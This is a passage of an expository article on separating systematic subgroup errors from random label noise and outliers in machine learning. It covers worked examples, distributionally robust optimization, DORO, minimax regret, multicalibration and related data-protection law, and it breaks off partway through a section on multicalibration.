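# Computationally identifiable errors: telling systematic subgroup failures from random label noise and outliers

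## Errors with a pattern, errors without one, and why the difference matters

Computationally identifiable errors are mistakes by a machine learning model that are concentrated in a part of the data that a simple rule can describe. Examples include a speech recognizer's errors on one regional accent and a credit model's errors on applicants from a handful of postcodes. Models also make errors that follow no rule, because someone recorded the wrong answer or because the case is an outlier. A list of a model's mistakes does not separate the two kinds, since each entry shows only that the prediction and the recorded answer disagree.

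The distinction matters for fairness because patterned errors often show that a model serves a particular group of people badly. It also matters for robustness, the study of how well models perform when their data are faulty, because scattered errors often indicate data that a model should not learn from.

### Loss, noise and errors that nobody can avoid

A classifier learns from examples. Each one pairs an input, such as the facts on a loan application, with a label, the answer the model should learn to give. The *loss* measures how wrong a prediction is on one example. The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Engineers usually train with the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the recorded label. This loss is about 0.1 at p = 0.9 and about 4.6 at p = 0.01.

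Ordinary training, called *empirical risk minimization* (ERM), minimizes the average loss over all examples. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) treats the population as a mixture of groups, so that the overall loss is the sum of α_k R_k, where α_k is the share of group k and R_k is its average loss. A group with 2% of the users has a weight of only 0.02 in that sum, so a model can have a high loss on that group while the average stays low. The gap between groups can also grow as the model is retrained. In one of the paper's simulations, two groups start at equal size with similar, high accuracy, and users leave in proportion to the errors they experience. One group loses a few users by chance, the retrained model then fits the other group a little better, and after 500 rounds almost nobody from the shrinking group remains.

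*Label noise* means recorded labels that differ from the true ones. In *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples*, Chibane, George and colleagues (2025) sort it by whether the chance of a wrong label is the same for every example, depends only on the true label, or depends on the example's features as well. Noise is *random* here when the wrong labels are independent of the inputs, as when a clerk occasionally ticks the wrong box regardless of what the form says. Noise is patterned when a rule can describe where the wrong labels fall, so a pattern in the errors can come from bad labels as well as from a model that serves a subgroup badly.

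An *outlier* is an example that does not come from the distribution the model should learn, such as a photograph of a boat in a dataset of bird photographs. Its label may still be correct.

Even the best possible predictor has some *irreducible error*, because the inputs do not fully determine the label. If it rains on 70% of the days with a certain weather map, the best yes-or-no forecast for those days is rain, and it is wrong on 30% of them. Random label noise adds to this error, at least when error is measured against the recorded labels. If a clerk flips 5% of the labels, a predictor that always gives the true answer still fails to match the record 5% of the time.

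A trainer can hope to repair only the *excess error*, which is a model's error in some part of the data minus the error that the best available predictor would make there. The forecaster above has an error rate of 30% and an excess error of zero. A high error rate in one part of the data therefore does not prove that the model is at fault, even when a very simple rule describes that part. Nobody observes the best predictor directly, so in practice people compare the model with the best alternative they can train, which gives only a lower bound on the excess error.

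### Regions that a rule can describe

A *region* is a subset of examples that a rule picks out, where a rule is a function f that returns 1 for examples inside the region and 0 for those outside. A *rule class* F is the set of rules that a learner or auditor can search, such as all linear functions of the inputs or all small decision trees (short sequences of yes-or-no questions). A region S is *computationally identifiable* for F if some f in F equals 1 exactly on S.

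The phrase "computationally identifiable" comes from work on calibration, the property that predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. *Multicalibration* (Hebert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2018) requires this match within every subpopulation that a given class of computations can pick out, including overlapping subgroups of a protected group, and not just on average. The work had appeared a few months earlier as *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017). The word "computationally" marks a practical limit, since an auditor working from the data can't find a harmed group if no rule that anyone can search for describes it.

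Whether an error is identifiable depends on the rule class F, so any claim that one is identifiable must specify F. Suppose a data set records 20 yes-or-no features for each person. There are about a million possible combinations of answers, so if the answers are spread evenly, almost every one of 10,000 people has a unique combination. If F allows rules that use all 20 features and list any combinations, it can pick out nearly any set of people, including those whose labels a clerk flipped at random, so nearly any set of errors has a "pattern". If F allows only conditions on one or two features, it contains just 800 rules, and a random set of flipped labels will hardly ever match one of them.

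Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, extended the idea from predicted probabilities to errors. Their toy example plots orange and green points on a plane, each with a positive or negative label. The trainer sees the positions and labels but not the colours. Within either colour alone, a line separates positives from negatives well. But ERM on the pooled data produces a line that makes more errors on the green points, and these errors cluster at the bottom of the plot among points with a positive label. The rule "low on the vertical axis and positive" describes this cluster without using colour. Lahoti and colleagues contrast it with outliers, such as those from label noise, whose larger errors are scattered randomly across the plane.

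Unlike the earlier definition, theirs uses a rule f(x, y) that takes both the input and the recorded label, so "positive" may form part of a region's description. This makes more regions identifiable in training, but the rule cannot be used to predict which new people are at risk, because they have no label yet.

### A worked example

Suppose a dataset contains labels for 10,000 people, 1,000 of whom share a visible feature. A clerk flips 5% of the labels at random, 50 among the 1,000 and 450 among the other 9,000. A trained model's predictions differ from the recorded labels for 300 of the 1,000, including the 50 with flipped labels. Among the other 9,000, they differ only for the 450 with flipped labels.

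Of the model's 750 apparent errors, 500 are cases where the model is right and the record is wrong. The other 250 are real mistakes, all in the group with the feature. Sorting the errors by person would not reveal this pattern, but comparing people with and without the feature does, because their error rates are 30% and 5%. A predictor that always gave the true answer would still show a 5% error rate in both groups, so the model's excess error is 25 percentage points in the group with the feature and zero outside it.

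Chance does not explain the gap. Flips alone would give about 50 errors in a group of 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 7, far below the 300 observed. But this calculation is valid only for a rule chosen in advance. Somebody who searches 800 rules, each covering 1,000 people, should expect the worst group to show roughly 70 errors even if the clerk's flips are the only source of error. A moderate gap found by searching therefore needs to be checked on fresh data.

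A trainer can respond to the 750 errors in several ways. The percentages below are shares of total weight in the next round of training, where each person starts with a weight of 1.

| Action | On wrong labels | On the 250 real mistakes | On the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 5.0% | 2.5% | 10.0% |
| Double the weight of all 750 errors | 9.3% | 4.7% | 12.1% |
| Double the weight of everyone in the region | 5.0% | 4.5% | 18.2% |
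| Discard all 750 errors | 0% | 0% | 7.6% |
| Discard only the 450 errors outside the region | 0.5% | 2.6% | 10.5% |

Doubling the weight of every error doubles the weight of 500 wrong labels as well as that of the 250 cases worth learning from. If we instead double the weight of everyone in the region, those 250 cases get almost the same emphasis, and the share of wrong labels stays the same. The difference grows with the weight. The 9,000 people outside the region have 8,550 correct labels and 450 wrong ones, so at a weight of 19 per error the wrong labels exactly balance the correct ones, and the labels for nine tenths of the population become useless for training.

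Discarding all 750 errors removes 30% of the group and 5% of everyone else. This cleans the data, but it also throws out all 250 correctly labeled cases that contradict the model. The old model then fits every remaining example, so its measured error rate is zero and retraining has no errors to correct. When used, it still misjudges one in four people with the feature.

### Opposite remedies

The example is artificial, but both remedies are in common use. The first, giving more weight, is commonly tested on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which waterbirds mostly appear over water and landbirds over land, so a model can do well on average by relying on the background. The minority groups are waterbirds over land and landbirds over water. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) describes a procedure that flagged 462 training photographs without using group labels. Of these,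 169 were among the 240 minority photographs, a recall of 70.4% and a precision of 36.6%. Giving the flagged photographs extra weight raised worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst, from 57.3% to 80.8%. With the true group labels, worst-group accuracy was 85.8%.

So the remedy worked even though nearly two thirds of the flagged photographs were ordinary. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* argues that such false alarms do little harm, and far less than missing a minority example. That is plausible when a false alarm is a correctly labeled photograph of a duck on a pond. The argument does not carry over to data where the false alarms are wrong labels, as with the 500 flips above.

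The opposite remedy is to ignore the suspect examples. Cross-entropy loss is most sensitive to examples whose recorded labels the model finds unlikely. Its slope with respect to p, the probability the model assigns to the recorded label, is −1/p, which is −100 when p is 1% and about −1.1 when p is 90%. Mislabeled examples tend to have low p, so *Hard Samples, Bad Labels* (2025) proposes loss functions whose gradient falls to zero or changes sign for examples that are probably mislabeled, which keeps the model from being trained to fit those labels. Other methods, summarized in *Step-E* (2025), clip large losses or train only on examples with small ones. Step-E's own method controls whether an example is used in training at all, and is meant for both label noise and outliers.

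Chibane and colleagues show that a detector of mislabeled points can mistake correct examples in a small class for errors. They built a two-class data set with 90% of the points in one class and 10% in the other, and mislabeled five points in each. A detector then ranked all points by how far the model's confidence supported the recorded label. Because the model was underconfident about the small class, the detector marked every example in that class as untrustworthy. After the researchers calibrated the model, the detector flagged points from both classes, as it should. Calibration improved the detector, but it corrects confidence class by class. The model may remain underconfident about a neglected group within a class, because the labels don't identify that group.

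Both remedies usually start from the same signal, high loss. In *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue that the central weakness of a prominent line of fairness and robustness methods is the assumption that high-loss samples are informative, because selecting by loss picks up wrong labels along with minority examples. *Differences Between Hard and Noisy-labeled Samples* (2023) supports this with direct measurements. In its data sets, which had controlled degrees of difficulty and label noise, loss rose and confidence fell as either increased.

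Wrong labels and minority examples may be distinguishable by how their losses behave during training. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) argues that wrong labels produce erratic losses while minority examples have consistently high ones, so repeatedly selecting the examples with the highest losses will favour the minority. In its supporting experiment, which added 10% and 20% random label noise to CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, weighting by loss did better than weighting at random. Counting the wrong labels among the selected photographs would have given stronger evidence. The argument is also in tension with Area Under the Margin, a well-known method that treats persistent difficulty with an example as a sign of a wrong label rather than a neglected group. As Chibane and colleagues describe it, this method averages, over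 the course of training, the gap between the model's confidence in the recorded label and its confidence in the strongest alternative, and takes a persistently low or negative gap as a sign that the label is wrong.

### Max-min fairness and missing group labels

Much of the fairness work on this problem follows the philosopher John Rawls, who held that inequalities should be judged by how the worst-off fare. In machine learning this principle becomes *max-min fairness*, which Lahoti and colleagues define as choosing the available model h that maximizes the lowest U_s(h) across groups, where U_s(h) is the model's expected utility, such as accuracy, for group s.

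In the example above, accuracy against the record is 70% in the group and 95% elsewhere, or 92.5% overall. Suppose another model reaches 85% in the group and 92% elsewhere. Its average is 91.3%, so ERM selects the first model and max-min fairness selects the second. Max-min fairness also differs from parity, which asks for a small gap between groups. A model with 70% accuracy for everybody has no gap, but compared with the first model it makes nine tenths of the people worse off and helps no one. Lahoti and colleagues give health care and face recognition as uses where that would be unreasonable. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025) mix up the two ideas in their survey, *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*, where they write Rawlsian fairness as minimizing the variance of utility across groups, a target that equally bad service for every group would also meet.

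Max-min fairness requires a definition of a group. If any set of cases can count as one, the worst-off group is the set of all the model's errors, where accuracy is zero. In the example, two thirds of those errors are cases with wrong labels. Wang and colleagues themselves warn that the least advantaged group may be mainly misclassified cases, and that improving the model for them can leave truly disadvantaged communities unhelped and make the model highly sensitive to outliers. Group membership labels would remove much of this difficulty, but they are often unavailable.

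The law sometimes prevents lenders from collecting the data they would need to check for unfairness between groups. In the United States, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information*, part of its Regulation B on credit, bars creditors from asking about an applicant's race, color, religion, national origin or sex. Exceptions include self-tests for compliance and the monitoring data that mortgage lenders must collect. In 2020 Lahoti and colleagues described the resulting dilemma for lenders, who had to be fair without the data to check. A final rule of April 2026 eased the fairness requirement. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, the rule removed the "effects test" from Regulation B and stated that the underlying statute does not recognize liability for disparate impact, meaning harm to a group without intent. The Government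 Accountability Office's report to Congress, *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), gives July 21, 2026 as the effective date. None of the changes that the CFPB lists for the rule lifts the ban on asking.

European law has moved toward allowing the use of sensitive data in narrow cases. The General Data Protection Regulation restricts the processing of sensitive categories such as ethnic origin and religious belief. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) adds an article to the AI Act that lets companies process such data in exceptional cases to detect and correct bias. The earlier exception covered only providers of high-risk systems, while the new one also covers organizations that deploy those systems, as well as other AI systems and models. The processing must be strictly necessary, detecting and correcting the bias must be impossible with other data (including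 synthetic or anonymized data), and the company must delete the sensitive data afterwards. The article does not require the newly included companies to look for bias.

Even where the law permits asking, people decline to answer. Wang and colleagues cite a figure that 14% of teenage Meta users share their complete profiles. Hashimoto and colleagues note that it may also be unclear beforehand which groups need protection. For example, a company could record the sex and race of every user of a speech recognizer and still miss the speakers of one dialect.

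An auditor without group labels can infer membership from correlated features, or a trusted third party can hold the sensitive data. *Beyond Internal Data* (2025) notes that inferred attributes often introduce bias and legal concerns, and that data held by third parties remains difficult to access in practice. An auditor can also search for regions of error without naming the group, but the data must still contain some information about it. Lahoti and colleagues concede that they cannot promise any improvement for a group if the remaining features and labels carry no signal about it.

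## Proofs about training on the highest losses

A trainer without group labels still knows the model's loss on every example. If the model performs poorly on a group, that group has high losses, so one way to protect it is to give more weight to the examples with the highest loss. Researchers have proved that this protects every group above a chosen size, and have also proved limits on how well it can work when some of the data are faulty.

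### Identical losses with opposite causes

Suppose a model predicts a yes-or-no answer for every resident of two towns, each with 10,000 people. In Northtown every label is correct, and the model errs on 500 people, all from one district. In Southtown the model is right about everyone, but a clerk flipped 500 labels at random. In both towns the model gives the recorded label a probability of 5% for those 500 people and 95% for everyone else. The two towns therefore have the same list of cross-entropy losses, with 500 of about 3.0 and 9,500 of about 0.05.

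The losses are the same in both towns, so any procedure that sets weights from the losses alone must treat the towns alike, whatever threshold it uses. Extra weight on the 500 examples helps the district in Northtown but teaches the model wrong answers in Southtown. Discarding them removes the wrong labels in Southtown, but in Northtown the model loses examples it needs to learn the district. The trainer needs other information, such as the residents' addresses, to tell the towns apart.

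### The worst reweighting of the data

*Distributionally robust optimization* (DRO) is training that minimizes the loss on the worst reweighting of the data within a stated limit. Its objective is

min over θ of max over Q in B(P) of E_Q[ℓ(θ; Z)],

where θ stands for the model's parameters, ℓ(θ; Z) is the loss on an example Z, P is the distribution of the training data, and B(P) is the set of permitted reweightings of P. If B(P) contains only P itself, the objective reduces to ERM.

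The simplest limit caps each example's weight at 1/α times its original weight. The worst reweighting then puts the maximum weight on the fraction α of examples with the highest losses and none on the rest. The inner maximum is therefore the average loss on that fraction, known as the *conditional value at risk* (CVaR). At α = 0.1, CVaR training minimizes the average loss on the worst tenth of the data.

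The guarantee for groups has a short proof. Take any group whose share α_k of the population is at least α. Moving all the weight onto this group multiplies each member's weight by 1/α_k, which is no more than 1/α, so the limit permits it. The maximum over permitted reweightings is thus at least the group's own average loss R_k:

R_k(θ) ≤ CVaR_α(θ) whenever α_k ≥ α.

This holds for all such groups at once, including overlapping groups and groups that nobody has thought to name.

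Hashimoto and colleagues use a different limit, based on the chi-square divergence. If w is the factor by which Q multiplies an example's weight, the divergence is the average of (w − 1)² over the original data. They prove the same kind of bound for a minority of share α when the divergence may be as large as (1/α − 1)², which is 81 at α = 0.1. The worst reweighting then gives zero weight to examples whose loss is below some threshold η and weights the others in proportion to how far their loss exceeds η. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) show in *DORO* that the worst group's loss is at most the CVaR, which is at most the chi-square DRO loss.

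Both bounds can be far above the loss of any real group. In the earlier example of 10,000 people with 750 apparent errors, the neglected group's measured error rate was 30%. With a loss of 1 for each error, the worst tenth of the data contains all 750 errors and 250 correct predictions, so the CVaR is 0.75. The chi-square limit of 81 allows all the weight to fall on the errors, so that bound is 1, which no error rate can exceed. Training on the CVaR weights would also raise the share of the 500 wrong labels in the next round from 5% to 50%, and that of the 250 real mistakes from 2.5% to 25%.

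Hashimoto and colleagues expect the bound to be tight if everyone within a group has the same loss, because the highest losses then all belong to the worst-off group. They expect it to be loose if a group with a low average loss contains a small tail of very high losses, since DRO then puts weight on a group that the model already serves well.

### Protecting a shrinking minority

The reason to accept these drawbacks is the feedback loop described earlier, in which a poorly served group shrinks as the model is retrained. Hashimoto and colleagues prove that if a group's loss is low enough to retain a sufficient share of its members, the group's share of the population stays above a chosen minimum in the next round. The DRO loss is an upper bound on every group's loss, so keeping it low in each round keeps every group above that minimum. In their two-group simulation, DRO kept the minority's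 accuracy at about 80%.

They also tested DRO on an autocomplete system. Crowd workers retyped tweets written in African-American English or Standard-American English, then rated the system and said whether they would continue to use it. The researchers used these answers to simulate how the user base would change over time. DRO raised median satisfaction for the minority dialect from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and retention from 0.7 to 0.85, but made results slightly worse for the majority.

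A smaller example in the same paper shows both the appeal of DRO and its weakness. Nine tenths of the population have values near −1 and one tenth have values near +1. The model must predict one number for everyone, and each person's loss is the distance between that number and their value. ERM gives about −1, which leaves the minority with a loss of about 2. DRO gives a number close to 0, so both groups have a loss of about 1. Now suppose the minority's true values are also near −1, but a clerk left out the minus signs. The data are the same, so DRO still gives a number near 0, although the right answer is now about −1, as ERM gives.

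Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They write that high-loss points created by an adversary "can easily resemble a minority group", and that both adversaries and heavy noise make the DRO bound much looser. They leave open whether an algorithm can be both fair to unknown groups and robust to outliers. They also advise against using their method for loans, criminal justice or admissions, because the minorities that DRO implicitly protects may differ from the demographic groups known to have suffered discrimination.

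### Subtracting the loss that nobody can avoid

DRO can fail even when every record is accurate. *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) proves this with two distributions. One always produces 0.1, and the other produces 0 or 1 with equal probability. The task is to estimate both means with a single number, either 0.3 or 0.6, with squared error as the loss.

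The estimate 0.3 has a loss of 0.2² = 0.04 on the constant, and the estimate 0.6 has a loss of 0.5² = 0.25. On the coin, the estimate 0.3 is off by 0.3 half the time and by 0.7 the other half, so its average loss is (0.09 + 0.49)/2 = 0.29. The estimate 0.6 has an average loss of (0.36 + 0.16)/2 = 0.26 on the coin.

| Estimate | Loss on the constant | Loss on the coin | Worst loss | Regret on the constant | Regret on the coin | Worst regret |
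|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.21 |

DRO compares the candidates' worst losses, 0.29 for 0.3 and 0.26 for 0.6, and picks 0.6. This choice lowers the loss on the coin by 0.03 but raises the loss on the constant by 0.21. Most of the loss on the coin is irreducible, since even predicting its true mean of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.25. *Regret* is a model's excess error on a distribution compared with the best candidate for that distribution, so it leaves out the irreducible part. *Minimax regret optimization* chooses the model whose largest regret is smallest, which here is the one that predicts 0.3.

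The problem would remain even if any number were allowed, not just the short list of candidates. DRO would choose 0.5, as if the constant did not exist, and minimax regret would choose 0.3, halfway between the two means. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023) explain in *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization* that this happens because one very noisy distribution can dominate the maximum, and training then overlooks the others.

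Agarwal and Zhang also prove that minimax regret can be learned from samples. With n training examples, the worst regret of the trained model exceeds the best achievable worst regret by an amount of order B/√n, where B is the largest factor by which any of the test distributions increases an example's weight. Their algorithm solves a full training problem at every step. For convex losses, Zhang and colleagues avoid this by training a separate model on each distribution alongside the main one and using that model's loss to estimate the unavoidable part. For m distributions, the number of samples needed is within a logarithmic factor of the known minimum. But their method must draw samples from each distribution separately, so it needs the group labels that DRO was meant to work without.

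Minimizing regret can also lead to a worse choice than DRO. Agarwal and Zhang's own example has three models and two distributions. The losses below follow that example, with its arbitrarily small constant set to 0.01.

| Model | Loss on the first distribution | Loss on the second | Worst loss | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

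Minimax regret selects B and DRO selects C. Model C is 0.01 worse than B on the first distribution and 0.50 better on the second, so Agarwal and Zhang consider DRO's choice arguably the right one. Minimax regret selects B because of model A, which is perfect on the first distribution and useless on the second, and so sets a standard on the first that no acceptable model can meet. They suggest this can happen in practice when the best models for different distributions vary greatly, possibly because of overfitting.

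Regret also fails to solve the problem of wrong labels if the reweighting is unrestricted. If all the weight may fall on the flipped labels, a model that always gives the true answer has a loss of 1 there, while a model that always gives the opposite answer has a loss of 0. If both are available, the truthful model has a regret of 1, the highest possible. But if the weights must follow simple rules that are unrelated to the flips, every sizeable region contains about 5% wrong labels. The truthful model and the best available model then both have a loss of about 5% in each region, so the truthful model's regret is close to zero. Subtracting the unavoidable loss therefore helps against random flips only if the reweighting cannot single them out. Adversarially reweighted learning (ARL), the method of Lahoti and colleagues, relies on a restriction of this kind.

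### Dropping the highest losses first

Zhai and colleagues took up the open question from Hashimoto and colleagues. Their method, *distributional and outlier robust optimization* (DORO), discards a small fraction of the highest losses and applies DRO to the rest. It assumes the contamination model of the statistician Peter Huber, in which the training data follow

P_train = (1 − ε)P + εP̃.

Here P is the clean distribution, P̃ is an arbitrary distribution of outliers, and ε < 1/2 is the share of outliers in P_train. The trainer sees only P_train but wants a low loss on every group in P. The DORO loss is the smallest DRO loss over all distributions P′ that could remain after removing a share ε of P_train. For a given model, removing the share ε with the highest losses gives this minimum.

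In each batch, the algorithm sorts the losses, drops the top fraction ε and takes a DRO step on the rest. With 1,000 examples, ε = 0.01 and α = 0.1, the CVaR version drops the 10 highest losses and minimizes the average of the next 99. The user has to choose ε because the true share of outliers is unknown, and the theory requires ε to be at least that large.

This removes the right examples if the wrong labels have higher losses than the real mistakes. In the running example, 5% of the labels are wrong, so with ε = 0.05 the algorithm drops 500 of the 750 errors. If the model is equally confident in all its errors, the choice among them is arbitrary, and on average the algorithm drops 333 wrong labels and 167 real mistakes. The CVaR step then gives about 18% of the weight to wrong labels and 9% to real mistakes, down from 50% and 25% without trimming, but the ratio is still two to one. Trimming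 would remove exactly the 500 wrong labels if they had the highest losses, but if the real mistakes did, it would remove all 250 of them and leave 250 wrong labels behind.

### What the DORO theorems guarantee

One of the theorems compares the model that minimizes the DORO loss on contaminated data with the best model on clean data. It limits how common high losses can be on the clean distribution by assuming that the average of ℓ^(2k) is at most σ_2k^(2k) for some whole number k. The excess CVaR loss is then at most a constant times σ_2k ε^(1 − 1/(2k)). For the chi-square version, the exponent falls to 1/2 − 1/(2k), and k must be greater than 1.

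| Assumption | CVaR excess | At ε = 0.01 | Chi-square excess | At ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded average of ℓ² (k = 1) | ε^(1/2) | 0.10 | no bound | – |
| Bounded average of ℓ⁴ (k = 2) | ε^(3/4) | 0.03 | ε^(1/4) | 0.32 |

The figures omit σ_2k and the constants, which depend on α and k, so they show only how quickly the error shrinks as the data get cleaner. CVaR does better because its weights have a fixed maximum, while the chi-square weights keep growing with the loss.

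Zhai and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound. For some pairs of clean and contaminated distributions, no learner that sees only contaminated data can achieve an error of smaller order. This is because, as with the two towns, a small share of extreme losses may belong to the clean distribution or to the contamination, and the training data look the same either way.

A separate theorem concerns the worst group directly. If σ² bounds the average squared loss on the clean data and every group has a share of at least α, then

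worst-group loss ≤ max{3 × CVaR-DORO loss, (3σ/α) × √(ε/(1 − ε))}.

At α = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the second term is 30σ × 0.1005, or about 3.02σ. For a loss between 0 and 1, the bound is uninformative unless σ is below about 0.33, because it otherwise exceeds 1. The bound never falls below 3.02σ, however low training drives the DORO loss. The second term would fall to 0.3σ only if the share of outliers were about 1 in 10,000.

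The assumption alone also bounds a group's average loss. If the average squared loss over everyone is at most σ², then within a group of share α it is at most σ²/α, so the group's average loss is at most σ/√α. At α = 0.1 this is 3.16σ, for any model and without any trimming. The theorem's second term is smaller than σ/√α only if α exceeds 9ε/(1 − ε), so the smallest group must be more than nine times as large as the contamination. With the 5% of wrong labels in the running example, a group would need a share of more than 47%.

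These are worst-case bounds, and experiments by Zhai and colleagues suggest that DORO may do much better on real data. But their proof answers the open question positively only when outliers are rare compared with the smallest group, so it does not cover small minorities in data with ordinary rates of label error.

### Criticism and later theory

Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, object that DORO's theorems describe the exact minimizer of its loss, but its algorithm has no guarantee on error or running time. Nobody has shown how to approximate that minimizer efficiently, and Zhai and colleagues had noted that finding it is generally difficult for neural networks. Li and colleagues also consider DORO's assumptions unconventional, because its guarantees do not reduce to the classical results on learning with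 outliers when there is no shift between training and test data. They propose that any method in this area should reduce to ordinary outlier-robust learning when there is no shift, and to ordinary DRO when there are no outliers.

Their own result meets both checks and allows a stronger adversary, who inspects the clean sample and then replaces any fraction ε of it. The adversary can therefore delete chosen examples as well as add false ones. They replace CVaR, which they regard as too sensitive to extreme points, with a limit on the *Wasserstein distance*, the least total cost of moving probability from one distribution to another. Their theorem covers linear prediction with convex losses whose slope is at most ζ, such as logistic regression. For these models the worst-case loss equals

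average loss + ρζ‖w‖,

where ρ is the permitted distance and ‖w‖ is the size of the model's weight vector. An algorithm then only has to minimize an average plus a penalty. At each step it needs a weighted average of the inputs, which it computes with a robust estimator that tolerates corrupted points. The final error is of order ‖w*‖σζ√ε, where w* is the best weight vector and σ² now bounds the variance of the inputs in any direction. The error does not grow with the number of features, the running time is polynomial, and the theorem makes no assumption about the labels.

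This result is firmer than DORO's, but it addresses a different kind of shift. The Wasserstein limit covers changes in people's features, such as slightly different measurements at another hospital. The penalty ρζ‖w‖ does not depend on the data, so every example keeps an equal weight in the average. A neglected 2% of the population therefore still gets 2% of the weight, as in ERM.

In *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) study a single artificial neuron, which applies a fixed nonlinear function to a weighted sum of its inputs. They allow arbitrary label noise within groups and minimize the squared loss under the worst weighting of the groups. If OPT is the best neuron's loss on its worst group, their efficient algorithm finds neuron weights whose squared distance from the best weights is at most a constant times OPT, plus a small error. The constant is above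 1, and no polynomial-time algorithm can bring it down to 1 in this setting, even with a single group. OPT includes the label noise of the noisiest group, so poor labels in one group weaken the guarantee for every group. The algorithm also requires each example's group as input.

*Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination* (Kim, Jo and Chae, 2026) presents a method that uses no group labels. It searches for the share ε of examples whose removal makes the DRO loss smallest. For ordinary losses, this is the CVaR version of DORO. The paper extends it to survival analysis, which predicts how long patients live. The loss in survival analysis compares each patient with the others still under observation, so the examples do not have separate losses to sort. The paper's theory covers how to compute the method's steps and when they converge locally,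 and the evidence that groups benefit comes from experiments.

In one simulation, 90% of the 3,000 training cases came from a majority, 8% from a minority and 2% from an outlier distribution. Models were scored by the C-index, the share of comparable patient pairs that a model ranks in the right order, for which guessing gives 0.5. A standard survival model scored about 0.55 on the worse-served group. With reweighting but no trimming, scores fluctuated widely during training, and trimming 5% stabilized them at close to 0.70. However, the design favours trimming. The minority differs from the majority in the effect of one of two features, while for the outliers both effects are reversed and twice as strong, so the outliers tend to have higher losses than the minority.

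The results on patient records were mixed. On a breast cancer data set in which the researchers had altered the survival times of 2% of the training patients, the worst-group C-index for linear models was 0.501 with a standard model, 0.574 with chi-square DRO and 0.613 with the new method. On a second data set the scores were 0.618, 0.626 and 0.631, but these differences are smaller than the variation between repeated runs.

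## Proofs about finding a region where a model errs too much

A rule about addresses can describe the model's errors in Northtown, unlike the clerk's flips in Southtown, which no rule about the inputs can describe. Several papers formalize this difference. They define how badly a model errs across a whole class of rules, give an algorithm that finds and corrects the regions where it errs too much, and prove when a second model can predict the first model's losses.

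### A measure that covers every region

Suppose a model gives each input x a probability p(x) that the label y is 1. The *residual* is y − p(x). An auditor can learn little from one residual. If a borrower has a 20% chance of default and the model predicts exactly 0.2, the residual is still either 0.8 or −0.2. But if the probabilities are right, the residuals average about zero in any large region chosen without looking at the labels.

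*Multicalibration error* is the largest correlation between the residual and any test function c in a class C. Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues (2025), in *When does a predictor know its own loss?*, write it as

MCE(C, p) = max over c in C of |E[(y − p(x)) · c(x, p(x))]|.

"Correlation" here means the average product of a test function and the residual, and each test function returns a number between −1 and 1. The simplest test function returns 1 inside a region and 0 outside. Its correlation is the region's share of the data times the average residual there. If the model predicts 0.2 for a tenth of the population and the true rate there is 0.5, the correlation is 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03. A test function with a large correlation is called a *witness* that the model errs.

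Test functions may use the prediction p(x) as well as the input, and *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* has an example that shows why. Every member of a group has a 50% chance of the outcome, but the model predicts 1 for half of them and 0 for the rest. The average prediction for the group is correct, even though people with the same chance get opposite predictions. A test restricted to members with a prediction of 1 reveals the error, because their residuals average −0.5. In another example, half of a group is certain to have the outcome, the other half is certain not to, and the model predicts 0.5 for everyone. The model is calibrated on the group, so only a rule that separates the two halves can reveal the error.

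The same paper considers an auditor who, once the outcomes are known, picks out a set of people who did better than the model predicted. The learner may have neglected these people, or they may have been lucky. The paper holds the learner responsible for exactly those sets that some rule in the stated class could have identified from the data.

By this standard, random label noise is not a failure of the model. Suppose the inputs determine the true label, but a clerk flips 5% of the labels at random. A model that predicts 0.95 and 0.05 instead of 1 and 0 has residuals that average zero in every region, although each flipped label has a residual of 0.95 or −0.95. Patterned noise does produce a witness, because the definition treats the recorded labels as correct, and correcting the model in that region trains it to reproduce the clerk's mistakes.

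### Search, correct and repeat

The paper's simplest algorithm checks only average predictions:

1. Start by predicting 1/2 for everyone.
2. In each region of the class, compare the average label with the average prediction.
3. If the gap δ is larger than a tolerance α in either direction, add δ to the prediction of everyone in the region. Move any result below 0 up to 0, and any result above 1 down to 1.
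4. Repeat until no region has a gap larger than α.

Each correction lowers the squared loss. If the residuals in a region average δ, the average squared loss there falls by

E[(y − p)²] − E[(y − p − δ)²] = 2δ · E[y − p] − δ² = δ².

In the region where the model predicts 0.2 and the true rate is 0.5, the correction adds 0.3 to each prediction. The loss falls from 0.34 to 0.25, a drop of 0.3², or 0.09. If a correction pushes predictions outside the range from 0 to 1, moving them back never increases the loss, because the true probabilities lie in that range.

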